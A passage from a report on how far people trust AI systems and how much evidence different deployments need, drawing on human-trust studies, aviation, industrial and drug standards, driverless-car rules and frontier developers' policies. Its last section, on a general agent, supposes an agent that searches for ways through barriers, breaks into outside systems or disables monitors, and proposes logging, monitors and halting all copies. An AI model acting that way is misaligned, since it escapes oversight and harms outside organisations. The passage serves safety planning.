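The way a model words its answer can help or hinder that judgement. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025), people estimated the chance that a model's answers were correct. They overestimated its accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

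Small changes in wording can affect how readily people accept an AI's answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But…"* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with help from an AI search engine. When the engine began doubtful answers with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. This remedy requires a model that can detect to some degree when it is wrong, and the most accurate agent in the Princeton tests described earlier could barely do so.

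Explanations often increase trust whether or not it is deserved, although they are a popular remedy for misplaced trust. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people relied more on answers that came with an explanation, including wrong ones. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. This fits the earlier case of the retail manager who trusted a refund agent because its messages were courteous. Explanations help readers judge when to trust an answer if they contain something the reader can check, which a fluent argument may not.

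Telling people how accurate a model is has a modest effect on their trust, and experience can override it. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Vaughan and Wallach told people a model's accuracy and then let them see how it performed. People followed the model more when its stated accuracy was higher, but the performance they saw also changed their trust and could weaken the effect of the stated figure. Relying on experience is sensible after hundreds of cases, but someone who has seen only ten tasks may well have seen no mistakes, even from an agent that gets one in twenty wrong.

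Seeing a system make errors can lead people to trust it too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Participants forgave the human's mistakes more easily.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Showing users the AI's explanations or confidence made no significant difference overall. This average covers many kinds of task and display, so it doesn't contradict the studies in which particular wording helped. But a developer who adds explanations to a product should test whether they help users catch more errors, not only whether users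 like them.

### Why the last errors are the hardest to catch

Checking a system for errors becomes harder as it improves, because people are more likely to miss things that appear rarely. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in pictures that resembled luggage scans. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

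Suppose a clerk who reviews a refund agent's decisions behaves in the same way:

| Share of the agent's decisions that are wrong | Errors in 10,000 decisions | Share the clerk misses | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 16% | 160 |
| 1% | 100 | 30% | 30 |

Each error is now almost twice as likely to get through, but fewer get through in total, so the better agent is still safer at this job. Losses could still rise if the retailer responds to the improvement by giving the agent more valuable work. If it raises the refund limit from $200 to $2,000, the 30 missed errors could cost up to $60,000, compared with at most $32,000 for the 160 under the old limit.

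People also become less watchful when a system performs consistently. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers caught 82 per cent of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing and 33 per cent when it stayed constant.

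Sometimes the loss of attention outweighs the gain from a better system. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) describes an experiment in which 181 recruiters assessed job applications with help from AI. Those with the more accurate AI put in less effort and made worse assessments than those with the less accurate one.

Long use of AI may weaken users' own skills. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres adopted it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. This wasn't a randomised trial, so a heavier workload or different patients could explain part of the fall.

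Airports deal with the problem by inserting fake images of weapons into the scans that security staff check, so that staff see threats more often and managers can measure how many the staff miss. A retailer could similarly add refunds it knows are wrong to its clerk's queue. If the clerk misses most of them, having a human review every decision adds little protection.

### Would better information close the gap?

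Many people in the AI industry think the public distrusts AI because people are misinformed about it. The best evidence for this view is that experts are more optimistic than the public. The AI Index reports that 84 per cent of American AI experts expect AI to benefit medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44 per cent of the public. Yam and colleagues also found that Americans with more education were more open to AI in every healthcare task the researchers asked about. But AI experts also tend to gain from AI, so some of the difference between them and the public may come from their interests rather than their knowledge.

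Information can raise trust. In September 2026 the pollster Morning Consult showed 1,522 American adults 65 examples of AI doing good, such as detecting fraud and finding cancers early. *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics* (Scribner, 2026) reports that their trust in AI rose from 41 to 55 per cent. But this is little evidence that trust matches reliability, because every example was a success. One was a hospital system that cut deaths from sepsis by about 20 per cent. If the pollster had instead chosen the Epic model that missed two-thirds of sepsis patients in Michigan, trust might well have fallen. People would also have reacted the same way to the 65 successes whether AI failed once in a hundred uses or once in a million, so the extra trust was unwarranted by the causal test of Jacovi and colleagues.

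People may accept evidence that AI is accurate and still not trust it to work alone. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans who should read their medical scans if AI had been proven more accurate than a human. Only 3 per cent wanted AI alone, 14 per cent wanted a human alone and 81 per cent wanted both. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took this as a sign of distrust. Wanting both could also be sensible, since the Swedish screening trial got good results using AI and radiologists together. But where AI alone is better than the combination, insisting on a human reader would lead to more deaths.

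Familiarity doesn't reliably bring trust. In King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, says that even the people who use AI most are ambivalent about it. Among Americans under 30, most of whom use chatbots, the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 55 per cent in 2026.

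Critics of the misinformation view reply that people object to things a failure rate doesn't measure, most clearly job losses. Seventy-one per cent of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024, and a more reliable system would replace more workers. In Britain, ONS (2026) found that 77 per cent of adults named the use of personal data without consent as a negative effect of AI. A separate study found that 65 per cent expect the economic gains to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies (King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*).

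Power over people's lives seems to affect trust too. Americans were less willing to let AI decide insurance claims than to let it help with diagnosis, even though a wrong diagnosis can kill. One likely reason is that an insurer saves money by refusing a claim, whereas a doctor gains nothing from a wrong diagnosis. Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) found that the share of Britons concerned about using AI to assess welfare eligibility rose from 44 to 59 per cent in two years, while views of the benefits of most uses stayed stable. Facial recognition in policing concerned 39 per cent of people overall but 57 per cent of Black people. Part of that worry is about accuracy, since a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest, but a perfectly accurate system would also be better at surveilling people against their will.

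OpenAI's reputation was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024, and the gap has since grown to 12 points, according to Axios (2026). Both groups have access to the same ChatGPT, so party loyalty must have changed some people's opinions independently of the product's failures.

Better evidence should change people's beliefs about how often a system fails, which the experiments suggest are often badly wrong in both directions, but it may not change whether they want the system. Someone can accept that an AI system makes fewer mistakes than a welfare officer and still want a person they can argue with. Pollsters could separate these judgements by giving some respondents a system's audited failure rate, telling others that they would have a right of appeal to a human, and telling the rest neither. If distrust is mainly about mistakes, the failure rate should reduce it most.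 An older UK government survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, provides tentative, mixed evidence. What AI was for influenced people more than the stated risks or benefits, but clear measures to reduce the risks made them more willing to accept it.

People who distrust a company will also doubt the failure rates it publishes, which is one argument for independent audits. In *UK AI Compass*, a survey for the communications agency Diffusion, 80 per cent of the British public didn't trust the government to manage AI either, but 85 per cent wanted it to take stronger action. These answers are consistent if people want someone other than ministers or companies to check AI systems. Mr Branding's *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025) reports that 89 per cent of people polled by the Ada Lovelace Institute supported an independent regulator for AI.

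## How much evidence each kind of deployment needs

An independent regulator would still have to decide how much evidence to demand before people depend on an AI system. That should depend on how bad a failure could be, whether it could be corrected, how many people it could affect, whether they agreed to the risk, and what would happen without the system. An autopilot should therefore need more evidence than a film recommender.

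*The Evidence Ladder* (2025), a preprint about AI that scores and sorts people, ranks evidence in five levels: the developer's own tests, tests on past cases, an independent audit, a monitored field trial, and certification with continuing review. Under its rule, recommendations that people can ignore need only the first or second level. A hiring screen needs an audit and a monitored field trial, and a system that decides who gets welfare needs a field trial followed by certification.

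The rule is a good start, but it leaves out what would happen without the AI system. If a system misses 10 per cent of cases of an eye disease, a city hospital whose specialists miss 5 per cent should reject it. A rural clinic with no specialist may already be missing most cases, so the same evidence could justify using the system there. The rule also leaves out consent. A robotaxi's passengers choose to get in, but the cyclist beside it has no say, so the company owes the cyclist stronger evidence than it owes its passengers.

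### The effect of scale

If a system fails seriously once in every million uses, a retailer with 10,000 requests a month will see a serious failure about every eight years. At a billion uses a day, there will be 1,000 serious failures daily.

The benefits also grow with use, so a large number of failures doesn't by itself mean that the harms outweigh the benefits. But a fix is worth more when the system is used more. Spending $1 million on a fix makes little sense if it prevents one failure in eight years, but it makes a great deal of sense if it prevents 1,000 a day. A company can also investigate one failure properly and compensate the victim, but it could hardly do that 1,000 times a day.

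Heavy use makes evidence quicker to collect but no safer. At a billion uses a day, the failure-free test could confirm in three days that the failure rate is below one in a billion. But if the true rate were one in a million, the system would harm someone about every 86 seconds until the developer noticed and stopped it.

### Targets that engineers can and cannot test

American aviation rules set the strictest limits for the worst failures. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for aircraft designers, gives a limit for each way in which an aircraft's systems can fail. The last column applies the failure-free test to those limits:

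| Effect of the failure | Most often it may happen | Clean flight hours needed to confirm this |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 flight hours | 3,000 |
| Major, possibly with injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Catastrophic, with multiple deaths | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

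According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the aim was for all of an aircraft's systems together to cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. The limit for each catastrophic failure, less than one in a billion hours, comes from dividing that target equally among the roughly 100 failures assumed to be able to cause a fatal accident.

Nobody can test an aircraft for three billion hours, so engineers calculate the failure rate from parts they can test. If two pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation works when pumps fail from wear, but not when they share a design mistake. The FAA therefore generally rejects a design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, and expects designers to look for common causes such as a fire or faulty installation. When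 a complex system can't be tested exhaustively, the FAA relies partly on a disciplined development process. Even a calculated rate of one in a billion isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

Accidents can show that a system misses a reliability target much sooner than a safe record can show that it meets one. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes less than five months apart.

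Industrial control engineers set targets for one safety function at a time, such as a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a tank reaches 2.6 bar. The international standard, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels. In an example from the standard's publisher (IEC, 2022), a level 1 safety function cuts the frequency of a fatal accident by a factor of 80, from about once in 10 years to once in 800 years.

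| Safety integrity level | Reduction in risk | Clean trials needed to confirm the lower figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 100 times | 30 |
| 2 | 100 to 1,000 times | 300 |
| 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 3,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 30,000 |

These trials are feasible for a function that acts only when something goes wrong. A function that runs continuously has a limit on failures per hour instead. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives the loosest limit for level 4 as one failure in 100 million hours. Confirming that a system meets this limit would take about 34,000 years of running without a failure.

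A valve can also pass every trial and be unsafe because somebody specified the wrong pressure. The IEC cites a study of 34 incidents in which 44 per cent of control failures began with the specification, and more than 60 per cent were present before the equipment entered service. The refund agent's payment limit is a safety function like the valve, and a retailer could test it thousands of times in an afternoon without discovering that it should also have covered gift vouchers.

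Regulators judge whether a drug's benefits outweigh its harms rather than holding all drugs to one target failure rate. Developers collect the evidence in phases. Phase 1 tests safety on a few dozen volunteers, phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The participants consent, and in large trials an independent committee can recommend stopping the trial early.

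If none of 3,000 trial patients suffers a particular side effect, its rate is probably below one in 1,000, but the side effect could still harm many people after approval. American regulators approved RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach infection, in 1998 after trials in which about 10,000 infants received it. The manufacturer withdrew it the next year because it caused a bowel obstruction in roughly one infant in 10,000. Trials of the next two vaccines against the infection included more than 60,000 infants each.

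AI developers could copy these phases, but a drug stays the same between the trial and the pharmacy, whereas many AI models don't.

### Safer than whom?

The European Union's approval rules for driverless vehicles suggest a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on accident data for existing cars, buses and lorries. At 25 miles per hour, a fleet would have to drive 750 million miles without a death to confirm that it meets this limit. Manufacturers can therefore use other measures, and guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, lets them use simulations and replays of recorded trips as well as road tests.

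A limit based on past accidents compares a self-driving car with the average human driver. Engineers call this standard "positive risk balance". RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) defended it, arguing that waiting for perfect cars would leave worse drivers on the road. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) points out that a regulator could instead compare the car only with unimpaired drivers.

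The choice of which drivers to compare a car with can decide whether it saves lives. Drunk drivers are involved in about 30 of every 100 American road deaths. If sober drivers cause the other 70 and cover nearly all the miles, a car 10 per cent safer than average would reduce deaths from 100 to 90 by replacing every driver. If only sober drivers switched to it, deaths would rise to about 120, because the cars would cause nearly 90 and drunk drivers would still cause 30. This rough calculation shows that a car can be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most of the drivers it replaces.

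Recent rules judge driverless vehicles against a careful or competent human driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 calls for them to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The first global rules for driverless vehicles, which a UN forum approved in June 2026, require them to match or exceed a competent human driver and to pose no unreasonable risk, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

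The standard of "no unreasonable risk" often depends on the same comparison. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) found that under the EU rules and an earlier UN regulation, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a competently and carefully driven vehicle. German rules are less consistent. One passage sets the standard at no more danger than is typical of local traffic, and another sets it at more safety than human drivers provide. A third requires officials to revoke a permit if they cannot rule out a danger to life, which, taken literally, would ban every vehicle.

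The crash rates of careful drivers and sober drivers are both unknown, but regulators can ask, for each situation, whether a careful driver would have avoided the crash. They can therefore use the careful-driver standard in simulations and investigations, but it is hard to express as deaths per mile.

Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that no single comparison is enough to show that driverless cars are safe. In one thought experiment, driverless cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. The cars are much safer on average than human drivers, yet few people would accept them. In another, a whole fleet drives like an average 18-year-old. Regulators would have no specific defect to justify a recall, but the fleet could make the roads more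 dangerous because most drivers are older and safer.

Koopman therefore proposes several minimum standards, all of which a car must meet. These include no more harm overall than comparable human drivers cause, no substantial shift of risk onto a group such as pedestrians, and no behaviour for which a person would lose their licence. Once a car meets them all, nobody should hold it back for being imperfect. But failing one standard could keep a life-saving car off every road. Regulators can reduce that risk by restricting the car only where it fails. California's Department of Motor Vehicles did this in its order of November 2026, described earlier, which restricted Waymo's driving on freeways but not on city streets.

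### The case for early release

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a report for RAND, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated what waiting for safer cars would cost. They compared allowing driverless cars on sale once they were 10 per cent safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures they modelled:

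| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year the cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release future, the cars become about 90 per cent safer by 2035. Early release saved more lives in the long term in all 500 futures, and in the short term in most of them.

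The model in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) doesn't predict how fast people will adopt automated cars or how fast the cars will improve, so its results depend on what the user enters for both. The crucial assumption is that cars improve much faster once they are in wide use. Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that they could improve rapidly otherwise. Waymo's record is some evidence against this view, because with a fleet of a few thousand, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But those cars were driving on public roads in a handful of cities, so the record supports a limited early release better than a long wait.

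A regulator also couldn't tell whether a new car was 10 per cent safer. Proving it from deaths alone would take more than 40 billion miles of driving, by Kalra and Paddock's method. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

The strongest objections concern who bears the risk. The model adds up deaths, so it counts one pedestrian killed by an early car in 2021 and two passengers saved by a better car in 2050 as a net gain. Koopman imagines robotaxis that never kill a passenger but triple the danger to pedestrians. Total deaths would fall, but people who couldn't afford a robotaxi would be much more likely to die. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes an author who thinks regulators would have halted a drug trial that caused as many deaths as tests of driverless cars. That comparison is incomplete without the number of deaths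 in a control group, but drug trials do ask their participants for consent.

RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded a driverless-vehicle company, and said this had not influenced the report. A bad crash could provoke a backlash that stopped the whole industry, so Kalra thought the right time to release the cars was probably after they became just better than the average driver but before they were nearly perfect.

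### Releasing in stages

Staged release lets a developer collect evidence from real use without exposing everyone to the system at once. The developer starts with few users or a narrow operating domain. Before release, it needs to state in writing what would justify expansion and what would force a withdrawal, because a company with paying customers can usually find a reason to continue the deployment.

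The size of each step matters more than people might expect. After *n* uses without a serious failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. If the next stage has *k* times as many uses, the number of serious failures in it could average as many as

(3/n) × kn = 3k

Doubling the number of uses therefore risks about six serious failures, and a tenfold expansion risks about 30, no matter how long the clean record was. A developer that cannot accept six deaths needs to expand in smaller steps or add a barrier that makes each failure less harmful.

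*The Evidence Ladder* gives an example of a stopping rule. An employer tries an AI hiring screen in two business units for six months and compares how often it selects people from different groups. If any group's selection rate falls below an agreed level for two weeks in a row, the employer pauses the screen for the affected jobs and investigates.

The UN's rules for driverless vehicles also depend on evidence from use. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, record safety data in each vehicle and keep reporting on performance after release. A meeting record published by GlobalAutoRegs describes the drafts as relying more on these measures and a safety case than on pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits software that changes, if the regulator has the staff to read the reports and the power to act on them.

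### How frontier developers set their thresholds

Developers of the most capable models base their thresholds mainly on what a model can do, not on how often it fails. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, such as the deaths of thousands of people, and "Critical" if it could open up new routes. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model. The framework gives no number for "sufficiently", so outsiders can't check whether a model meets the condition.

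Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy put the burden of proof on the developer in at least one case. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would substantially help someone make biological or chemical weapons. About a week earlier, however, the company had narrowed the security standard for such models to exclude theft by the most sophisticated insiders.

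Other changes have weakened the commitment to stop. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though the company must announce the change and judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell short, arguing that stopping alone would do little good if less careful developers continued.

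That argument may be correct, but it means the thresholds no longer guarantee what they once appeared to. Developers do need to revise rules they wrote before they understood the technology. They could make revisions more credible by applying a looser rule only to models whose testing hasn't begun, so no company could move a threshold just as its next product reached it.

Developers also limit who can use a new model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work instead of releasing it to the public. This gave those organisations time to repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. But Anthropic didn't publish what failure rate would justify wider release or what rate would end the trial. A limited release also can't protect outsiders from an agent that reaches beyond its users' systems, as the break-ins during cybersecurity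 tests showed.

### Three worked examples

The following standards are this report's own application of the criteria above, and no regulator has adopted them. The numbers for the general agent are invented.

| | Refund agent | AI reader in cancer screening | General agent with wide access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst likely failure | Lost money or a privacy breach | A missed cancer | Serious harm to many organisations |
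| Can anyone undo it? | Usually, except for the breach | Often not | Often not |
| Exposure | 10,000 requests a month | 50,000 women per screening round | A million tasks a day |
| Consent | Customers can ask for a person | Women can ask for human readers | Outsiders have no choice |
| Without the system | Staff decide, with 5% errors | Two radiologists read each scan | People or narrower agents do the work |

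The retailer should first test the refund agent in a blind-marked trial on 1,000 past requests and pay people to try to trick it. The payment limits should be tested separately, because they have to work even when the agent fails. The agent can then handle orders under $200. If it completes 3,000 of these without opening a stranger's record, it probably does so less than once in 1,000 orders, and the retailer can consider expanding its use.

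Someone should check 100 randomly chosen decisions a week, including refusals, since a customer wrongly denied a refund may simply give up. If the agent gets 5 per cent wrong, as staff do, 12 or more errors in a week would happen by chance only about once in four and a half years. If its error rate rose to 20 per cent, the first week's check would find at least 12 errors about 99 times in 100. All requests should therefore go back to staff after 12 or more errors in a week, a single payment above the limit or a single breach of privacy. Any update to the model should mean running the original tests again.

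Before using an AI reader for mammograms, a hospital needs at least a randomised trial, like the Swedish one, of the arrangement it will use. Radiologists still read every mammogram in the Swedish trial, so it wouldn't justify letting the software clear women by itself. The hospital also needs to test the software on its own scanners and patients. Ten thousand ordinary screenings would include only about 60 cancers, enough to measure the share the software detects only to within about 10 percentage points. A set of past scans with 500 known cancers would narrow that to about 3.5 points, but it wouldn't show how the radiologists would respond to the software's scores.

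Missed cancers can take two years to be discovered, so the hospital needs faster signals. It should have two radiologists read a random sample of the scans that would normally get one reader. It should also track how many women they recall and how many cancers they find, separately for each scanner and software version. If the sample reveals clearly more missed cancers than before, or if an update changes the scores without explanation, the hospital should return to two readers for every scan.

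The slower check counts the cancers that appear between screenings. At the Swedish trial's rate without AI, 50,000 women would have about 88. A count of 106 or more, at least 20 per cent higher, would happen by chance about once in 30 times and should also stop the programme. These rules work only if the hospital keeps enough trained radiologists to go back to the old arrangement.

**The general agent.** Suppose a developer sells an agent that can use a company's email, payments and code, and customers give it a million tasks a day. A clean record can support using it for particular tasks, but can't rule out a rare disaster at that scale. So the developer also needs a safety case that outsiders with full access have reviewed, and barriers that don't depend on the agent behaving well. Aviation's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic is worth copying. Neither a mistake by the agent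 nor a fault in one monitor should be enough to cause irreversible harm.

Barriers need strict targets too. If the agent attempts a seriously harmful action once in 10,000 tasks, and a barrier lets through one attempt in 1,000, harm will occur once in 10 million tasks, or every ten days at a million tasks a day. A barrier ten times better would extend that to 100 days, but confirming its failure rate would take 30,000 staged attacks without a failure. The result would apply only to attacks like the staged ones, and a capable agent might search for a new way through.

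The developer should log every action that affects the outside world and have a separate monitor judge the actions themselves, not just the agent's explanation of them. The developer should also test the monitor with planted failures and be able to halt every copy of the agent within minutes. If the agent is confirmed to have broken into an outside system, disabled a monitor or bypassed a barrier even once, the developer should suspend that kind of access for all copies, since they share the fault. It should restore access only after it has found the cause and an outsider has tested the fix. Until a developer can meet these conditions, it should grant access one tool at a time and require a person to approve any irreversible action.
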